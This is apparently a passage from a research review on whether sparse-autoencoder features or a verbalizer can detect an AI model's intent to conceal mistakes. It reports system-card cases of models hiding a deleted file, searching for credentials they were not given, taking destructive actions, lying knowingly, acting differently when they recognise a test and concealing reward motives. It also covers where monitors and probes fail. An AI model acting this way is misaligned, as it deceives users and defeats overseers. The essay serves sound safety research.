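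Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer confabulates, making false claims about the input text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. These tests cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check, and no one has a comparable way to check claims about the model's motives.

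Agreement between the verbalizer and the features is weaker corroboration than it seems, because both methods take the model's activations as input. If those activations represent the topic of cheating, the SAE's cheating features will be active and the verbalizer will produce text about cheating, whether or not the model intends to cheat. Agreement does make a mislabelled feature less likely, since the verbalizer doesn't use the SAE's labels.

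Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but gave it a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's descriptions did. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, rebuilt the vectors and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector of the same size had less effect. The edit didn't ask for odd numbers, so this is decent causal evidence that the model was using what the descriptions stated. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently couldn't be reproduced on the public version of the model.

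Without an intervention like this, a description of a thought can't show that the thought affected what the model did. jaisood argues in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* that a readout can identify an influence on the model without showing whether it changed the outcome. In the case of the deleted test, Anthropic didn't check whether the thoughts about a grader affected what Mythos Preview did.

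Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the two methods on a model whose hidden motive was known. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An AI auditor then had to discover why the model behaved as it did. Giving the auditor an SAE didn't reliably help. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive that connected them. The verbalizer helped, although it had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model with the motive. This is a problem for the set version, because features for several parts of the behaviour were available but didn't reveal its purpose.

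### Steering that works in both directions

If the features active during misconduct help to produce it, strengthening them should make the misconduct more common. Anthropic tested this on a session in which the model had searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points in the session. The researchers reran the model on the transcript while steering towards or away from this feature at different strengths.

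Subtracting the feature and adding it both reduced the model's search for credentials. When the researchers subtracted it, the model didn't consider searching and continued the task by ordinary means. When they added it, the model stopped, pointed out that the task was unsafe and refused to continue. The refusals began well before the steering was strong enough to garble the output. In some other settings, moderate steering made the misconduct more common, while stronger steering led to refusal.

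Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and the fact that it is bad. A slight increase makes the act more salient, while a large one triggers refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature support this, since all were negative and intense, including "hateful" and "disgusted". But even the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so it accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

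A feature that is active during misconduct may represent a reason against it. "Policy violation" could be active in a cover-up because the model's behavior breaks a policy and the model represents that fact, and strengthening the feature might make the model more likely to disclose what it did. The set version has trouble explaining this because it implies that strengthening an already active feature makes no difference. The graded version can account for it if the intention exists only when the feature's strength is in a middle range. But that range would have to vary with the situation, since moderate strengthening had opposite effects in different settings.

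Features for wrongdoing weren't the most dependable way to change the model's behaviour either. Anthropic tested many directions for their effect on destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked the model to delete. The three groups with reliable effects concerned mood and temperament:

| Direction strengthened | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
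| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personalities, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

Destructive actions aren't necessarily concealed, so these results may not apply to cover-ups. But they show that a state can strongly affect whether a model misbehaves without representing the misbehaviour. For example, a calm mood could make the coding assistant more likely to delete the wrong file without being part of any intention to delete it.

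Anthropic also found that the effect of an individual feature often changed during post-training. There was no clear relation between what a feature did under steering and how much its activity had shifted. So a combination that accompanies hiding a mistake in one version of a model may do something else in the next. This is a serious difficulty for the constitutive reading, because if the same features at the same strengths lead to concealment in one version and refusal in another, the intention must depend partly on how the rest of the network uses them.

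### Knowing that it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so Anthropic also measured evaluation awareness. The researchers took conversations from automated audits, in which another model plays the user, and removed those that openly mentioned testing. They applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies and graded the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. They found it in 7.6% of turns, usually with no sign of it in the model's own text, and another 9.4% were unclear. In ordinary coding transcripts, they found it in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%.

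The 25-fold difference may partly reflect other ways in which audits differ from ordinary coding. Audits often involve shutdown threats, crimes or high stakes, and a verbalizer might describe any dramatic situation as a test. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in high-stakes use than in everyday coding.

The researchers also built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation, but only one prompt in each pair called it a test. The probe's scores were noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results, so at least one of the methods must be a poor measure of evaluation awareness. Anthropic has more confidence in cases that both methods flagged, and presents four in which the probe's score was in the top 5%. But if the methods were unrelated, both would still flag about four turns in every thousand (0.05 × 0.076 = 0.0038),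 so a few striking agreements would be easy to find in a large collection.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide better evidence that the verbalizer responds to evaluation awareness. In Claude Opus 4.6, the verbalizer reported more awareness when the model was steered towards it and less when the model was steered away. Rewriting test questions to look like real requests lowered the reported rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried. However, they don't treat the rates as calibrated. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer detected awareness less often than the model stated it. It detected none even on tokens next to the written statement. Any method that samples activations could easily miss a state that appears on so few tokens.

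### What changed in later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 keeps the same feature monitoring and adds a search in the opposite direction, starting from transcripts already flagged for concerning behaviour. The researchers gave a Claude-based investigator tools for inspecting the activations in these transcripts, including a search over every active feature. They instructed it to look for conflicts between the activations and the model's stated reasoning.

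The main pattern Anthropic found was "knowing dishonesty". In one example, a user asked the model to describe an image that wasn't there. The model made up a description and never mentioned in its reasoning that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" feature was active. In another, a "not legitimate" feature was active as the model gave up a correct claim because the user disagreed. Anthropic says the model knew its output was incorrect but didn't necessarily have a strategic motive.

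The image example is more convincing than the cover-ups because anyone can check that the image was missing. It also relies on only one feature, so it supports reading single facts from features rather than intentions from combinations of them. An investigator that can search every active feature for conflicts will probably find some by chance, and Anthropic doesn't report how many the investigator finds in honest transcripts.

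*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Claude writes the feature descriptions, investigates the transcripts and grades the verbalizer's output, and the verbalizer began as a copy of a Claude model. If Claude models tend to see scheming where there is none, all of these steps could repeat the error.

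Anthropic now relies on the verbalizer instead of SAE features to detect thoughts about graders. It applied the verbalizer to 50 random tokens in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5% of episodes, it found signs that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned one. Anthropic calls the result preliminary. If one positive token is enough to count an episode, a false alarm on one token in a thousand would by itself flag 4.9% of episodes. Other early experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the signs aren't merely confabulated, but it doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates.

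Suppressing evaluation awareness has also had different effects in different models. In Mythos Preview, it modestly increased cooperation with misuse and had little effect on deception. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a secondary summary, reports a larger increase in deceptive behaviour for that model than for earlier ones. In Opus 4.8, deception and important omissions both rose, and the model often identified a concern in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer. But steering along arbitrary directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had weaker effects of the same kind, and the steering made the output worse in general. Some of the extra omissions may therefore come from general damage to the model rather than from reduced evaluation awareness.

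In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. This is a weaker claim than awareness of deception, because a model can represent that it is breaking a rule without representing anyone it wants to mislead. The claim therefore doesn't require features bound to particular parties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. That finding concerns the model's overall behaviour and internals, and doesn't settle whether a combination of features can identify an intention to conceal.

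## Tests the claim could fail

Anthropic's researchers chose which features to describe after they knew what the model had done, so their cases could hardly have counted against the hypothesis. In a fairer test, researchers would name a set of features in advance and state which results would refute the claim. The set version is the easiest to test this way because its prediction is the simplest, that the assistant intends to hide its mistake exactly when every feature in the set is active.

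### A test with matched cases

A researcher would start with practice transcripts and use them to settle everything that someone could later adjust to fit the results. This includes the SAE, the features in the set, the strength at which each counts as active, and the stretch of text in which all of them must be active. Suppose the set is "concealment", "mistake", "assistant" and "user", and the stretch is the 200 tokens before the assistant starts its summary or story. The test then uses new transcripts of four kinds:

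- Deliberate concealment: the assistant deletes the user's settings file, leaves this out of its summary and denies it when asked.
- Accidental omission: the assistant deletes the file, overlooks this when it sums up a long session, and admits it when asked.
- Fiction: the assistant deletes nothing but writes a story in which a coding assistant deletes a settings file and hides it.
- A user who conceals: the user has deleted a colleague's settings file and asks for a summary that doesn't mention it.

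All four kinds should use the same file names and mention deletion, mistakes and hiding about equally often. Otherwise the set could pass the test just by responding to these words. *Position* (2026) tested existing deception probes on honest text that kept the surface features of deception, and the probes often responded to harmless sarcasm and recitation.

The hardest part is deciding which omissions were deliberate. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model that appears to deceive may have learned a reflex, as when researchers train it to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, or it may be playing a role the prompt suggests. The prompt may also have changed what the model believes, so that a statement that looks like a lie is honest.

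Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation slightly to see whether the behaviour changes too, as in the earlier test with the automated archive. The researcher should exclude cases that stay ambiguous and report how many there were.

A false denial also requires the assistant to know that the file is gone. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) describes a way to check this by asking a model a hard question about a chain with a missing link, then an easier question that depends on the same link. If the easier answer shows that the model knows about the gap, a wrong answer to the hard question looks less like an honest error. For the coding assistant, the easier question could be whether the settings file still exists, asked in a separate copy of the session so that it doesn't affect the original.

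The set has to predict two things the assistant hasn't done yet: whether its summary will omit the deletion, and whether it will answer falsely when the user asks where the file went. It also has to do better than three rivals, which the researcher prepares on the practice transcripts:

- the single feature that predicts concealment best
- a linear probe trained to recognize concealment
- 1,000 random sets of four features that are each active about as often as the originals

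The probe is a serious rival. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes classified politically motivated falsehoods with an AUC of at least 98% in all but the smallest model. (AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one, so 50% is guessing.)

The probe should be trained on hidden mistakes instead of deception in general. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception raised it by up to 0.108. The larger figure comes from choosing the best match after seeing the results, so it is an upper limit.

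### Why false alarms matter most

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts involve an intention to conceal and the other 900 are fiction about concealment. The set of features is active in 90 of the 100. If it is also active in 60% of the fiction, it produces 540 false alarms, and finding it active raises the probability of an intention to conceal from 10% to just 14% (90 of 630). If it is active in only 2% of the fiction, it produces 18 false alarms, and the probability rises to 83% (90 of 108).

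Detecting more of the real intentions would barely raise the probability. Even if the set were active in all 100, a 60% false-alarm rate would keep it at 16%. So a researcher who collects only examples of concealment can't tell a useful set from a nearly useless one.

Showing that false alarms are rare also takes many stories. If the set is active in one of 50, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to almost 11%. At that rate, the probability would fall from 83% to 48%. Accidental omissions and users who hide something need separate false-alarm rates, because a set that is inactive in fiction might still activate whenever a user hides something.

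Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on single features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each model, layer and data set, they took the 100 features that most clearly separated worked reasoning from ordinary text, which is how earlier studies had found "reasoning features". They then inserted a few words that strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the setup, this raised the activity of 45–90% of the features, counting small increases. In the three main models, 23–66% of the features showed a large increase.

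Next, they had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for exceptions to 248 of the remaining features. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated them, and paraphrased real reasoning so that they stayed inactive. None of the 248 met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is strict, since a model given up to ten rounds could probably find exceptions to many useful labels. The result is still strong evidence against accepting such labels without testing them.

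Ma, Liang and colleagues say their results leave open whether reasoning is spread across many features. A set of features should be harder to activate by accident than a single feature, because all its members must be active. But a harmless sentence such as "The user can ask the assistant to restore hidden files deleted by mistake" might activate them all. A test of the claim that mental states are combinations of features should include many sentences like this.

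### Steering two features at once

A set of features that passes the matched test is a good sign of an intention, but it might not help produce one. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this point. Two networks could behave identically on every natural prompt and still respond differently when a researcher pushes their activations in a direction that natural prompts never do. Observing a network on natural prompts therefore can't, in general, establish how it will respond to steering.

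Guo and colleagues illustrate the gap with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature their statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%, despite changing the activations much less.

Across four models, predictions based on correlations got the direction of an ablation's effect right in only 17–35% of cases. This is worse than guessing, probably in part because the probes read only the last token and so predicted no effect for features active only on earlier tokens. Predictions based on the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes, were right in 91–97% of cases.

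To test whether the combination matters, a researcher could steer with two members of the set, A and B, separately and together. The sessions should be ones in which the assistant has deleted a file and the other members are already active. Suppose the assistant hides the deletion in 2% of runs without steering, 5% with A, 6% with B and 30% with both. A adds 3 percentage points and B adds 4, so simple addition predicts

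2% + 3% + 4% = 9%

Percentages can be misleading near zero, so the researcher should also compare odds. The odds are 2/98 without steering, or 0.0204. A multiplies them by 2.58 and B by 3.13, so if the effects add on the log-odds scale, steering with both should give

0.0204 × 2.58 × 3.13 = 0.165

which is a probability of about 14%. The observed 30% is well above either prediction, which suggests that A and B do something together that they don't do separately.

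The experiment needs many runs. With 200 per condition, the unsteered rate of 2% would be based on four cases, and the excess on the log-odds scale would be only about 1.4 standard errors. With 1,000 per condition, it would be about 3.1.

The excess could also occur because steering with two features pushes the activations further than steering with one, and concealment may begin once the push is large enough. The researcher should test this by steering with A alone at a higher strength, B alone at a higher strength, and A with an unrelated feature, each with the same total push as A and B together. If any of these also gives 30%, the effect isn't specific to the combination of A and B.

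Some excess is normal. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed hundreds of subsets of the 16 most active features on each prompt and measured the effect on the output. They then tried to predict the effects of removing new subsets, first by adding up the effects of individual features and then by including a term for each pair.

Addition alone predicted the effects of removing features well. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets averaged 0.978, and the pair terms raised it to 0.996. Addition was much less accurate for steering. With 16 published steering features in Llama 3.1 8B, it failed to explain 64% of the variation in the model's performance on a set of exam questions, and pair terms reduced this to 39%.

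The pair terms improved the rankings in all 18 combinations of model and task that Ma, Mei and Sala tested. The tasks included copying words and matching verbs to subjects, which give no reason to suspect a mental state. An interaction between A and B is therefore far from sufficient for the causal reading of the set version, though it is necessary. The interaction should also be larger than that between ordinary pairs of features and affect concealment more than unrelated behaviour.

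### Steering into unnatural states

Steering can also put a network into states that it would never enter by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) warns that the network may then produce the expected behaviour through "hidden pathways" that it doesn't normally use. The steering would then seem to confirm a hypothesis about how the network normally works when it had only exposed an unusual pathway.

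Joint steering is especially likely to push activations outside their natural range. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, with feature A measured along one axis and feature B along the other. Setting either feature to 1 and the other to 0 gives a point on the edge of the disc, but setting both to 1 gives a point 1.41 from the centre, well outside it. That combination never occurs naturally, even though each feature is at a natural strength. The jump to 30% might only show what the model does in that unnatural state.

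Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods, including SAE reconstructions and a replication of Feng and Steinhardt's work on binding labels. They stress that a departure does no harm to a result if the later layers ignore the direction in which the activations moved. They demonstrated harmful departures in artificial examples, so it is unclear how often these arise in language models.

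If natural activations lie on a curve, steering in a straight line moves them off it. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering along the curve kept a model's predictions much closer to the intended ones than steering in a straight line did.

Guo and colleagues report that steering moves activations almost entirely outside the directions in which their natural examples varied. This shows little, because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time. Eleven points can vary in at most ten directions, so almost any push in a space with thousands of dimensions would fall outside them.

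Researchers can at least report how far steering moves the activations. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), a study of networks that plan routes, gives three measures for each steering strength. At the lowest strength, the change was 15% as large as the original vector, the vector became 3% longer, and its cosine similarity to the original was 0.99. At the highest, these figures were 50%, 16% and 0.90.

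For the coding assistant, a more direct safeguard would be to steer A and B only at strengths that occur together in natural transcripts. The researcher could also check that the steered assistant still writes working code, and that it stops hiding the deletion when the user already knows about it. Damage to the model could make it leave things out, but probably wouldn't make it do so only when this kept the user from finding out about them.

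### Results that would count against the claim

Six results would each defeat some form of the claim.

| Result | What it defeats | What could survive |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant deliberately hides the deletion while the set is inactive | The constitutive reading of the set version, and the indicator reading if this is common | The set as one of several causes |
| The set is active when the assistant has no intention to hide anything | The constitutive reading of the set version, and the indicator reading if this is common | The set as a cause that needs other conditions |
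| Ablating the set changes nothing | The causal and constitutive readings of the set version | The indicator reading |
| One feature predicts and steers just as well without the others | The causal and constitutive readings of the set version | The single-feature version |
| The set fails in other contexts, or in SAEs with other seeds or sizes | The constitutive reading of the set version, and any general indicator claim | An indicator for one SAE and one kind of session |
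| Swapping who conceals and who is kept in the dark changes the behaviour, but the same features stay active | Every reading of the set version, and the graded version if the strengths also stay the same | The structured version |

Researchers have observed something like each of these, though usually with single features or probes instead of a fixed set.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, found deception without the expected features. They gave each model the role of a secret team leader in a game, where the other players asked which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model examined with an SAE, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive during the lies, while one for secrecy was reliably active.

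The models lied in a game that rewards lying, so they may only have been playing a role. A deception feature that stays inactive during role-play might be working exactly as monitoring requires. The study is therefore stronger evidence against those labels than against the set version.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by adjusting more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. None of these features made the model tell the truth when turned all the way down. Turning down features about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method could at least control topics.

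This result is relevant to claims about sets of features, although DeLeeuw and colleagues report no test of a fixed set. If one of these features had been a necessary part of an intention to deceive, turning it down should have stopped the lie. A defender of the claim could reply that the SAE's reconstruction error, or a near-duplicate feature, still carried the missing content. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

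A null result from ablation is more convincing when the same procedure has clear effects elsewhere, as it did for Liu and Deng. A researcher could first show that removing the "mistake" feature changes how the assistant describes an ordinary bug. If removing it then didn't change a cover-up, it would be harder to argue that the ablation was too weak.

Features active without the behaviour are the best documented of the six possible failures. Ma, Liang and colleagues examined 248 features and found that all of them were active on some text that contained no reasoning. The deception probes in *Position* responded to honest text. Neither study used a fixed set of features, so they don't show how often such a set would produce false alarms.

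The evidence on whether one direction does as well as a set of features is mixed. *Telling FIBS* shows that a probe can be very accurate without a list of features, though a probe's direction may itself combine many features. In Deng and colleagues' questions about countries, steering with a whole module worked somewhat more often than steering with a single feature. For an intention to conceal, nobody seems to have compared a set of features chosen in advance with both a probe and the best single feature.

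*Telling FIBS* also reports probe results that did not transfer between settings. Some models had hidden goals and falsely denied having them. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probes caught 94% of these denials when the model was serving an "enterprise" tier, but only 2% when it was serving a "free" tier. The probes may have failed in the free tier, or the model may not have represented its denial as false there. The same ambiguity would arise if a set of features worked for coding sessions but failed for emails.

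Transfer between SAEs is also poor, as the earlier results on seeds and dictionary sizes show.

Feng and Steinhardt's swapped binding labels are a clear precedent for the last result in the table, though they don't involve intentions. The matched test would check for the same problem in concealment by including users who conceal something. A set of features fails if it is active whichever party is hiding something, even if it never responds to fiction.

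### When to blame the SAE

A defender of the hypothesis can always blame a failed test on the SAE instead. This may well be correct, since SAEs fuse features, miss rare ones and leave part of each activation vector unexplained. The defence is fair when there is evidence besides the failed test that the SAE is at fault.

One way to get that evidence is to run the assistant on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activations. If it stops hiding deletions but otherwise works normally, the reconstructions have probably lost information that the intention depends on, and the SAE is at fault. If it hides deletions as often as before, the features carry enough information for the behaviour, at least at that layer. A failed test would then count against the chosen set of features, though a different set might still succeed.

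The researcher may also have chosen the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that track the input from features that drive the output. Features that track the input steer poorly even when their labels look relevant. So if steering fails with features chosen by their labels, it is reasonable to retry with features chosen for their effect on the output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) finds only a fairly weak link between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers.

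Sometimes a test fails because of the researcher's categories. Friedman and Duede point out that probes of the Othello model gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified squares as black and white or as "my turn" and "your turn". A coding assistant might likewise represent whether the user would object to something, but not whether it is concealed. A set of features built around "concealment" would then fail the test even if a better-chosen set existed.

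Each of these defences is reasonable once, if it leads to a new prediction that the researcher tests on new transcripts. If they can be repeated without limit, the claim becomes untestable, because there are so many possible sets of features that a defender can always propose another. The insider-trading experiment in *The Secret Agenda* shows how tempting it can be to do so. After the labelled features failed in the game, DeLeeuw and colleagues found that unlabelled activations separated prompts on which a model made illegal trades from those on which it refused. But with 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some features would separate the two groups by chance. The features that separated them best included some for securities regulation and for quantity fields in structured data, which may reflect how the prompts were written.

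A researcher can prevent this by setting a limit in advance. For example, the plan might allow three SAE sizes, three seeds for each size, and one feature set per SAE. If none of the nine sets beats both the best single feature and the probe on held-out transcripts, the researcher gives up the set version of the claim for this intention in this model. A researcher who would dismiss a failure because the SAE was unreliable also can't treat a success with the same SAE as proof.

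How far a defender can blame the SAE for a failed test also depends on the reading. On the indicator reading, a faulty SAE is a poor detector, and a better one may work. On the constitutive reading, the intention *is* a set of active features, so defenders have to say which features they mean. If they mean the features of a particular SAE, any fault in that SAE counts against the claim. If they mean the network's true features, which existing SAEs may not have found, they need to explain how anyone could recognize those features without first assuming the hypothesis.
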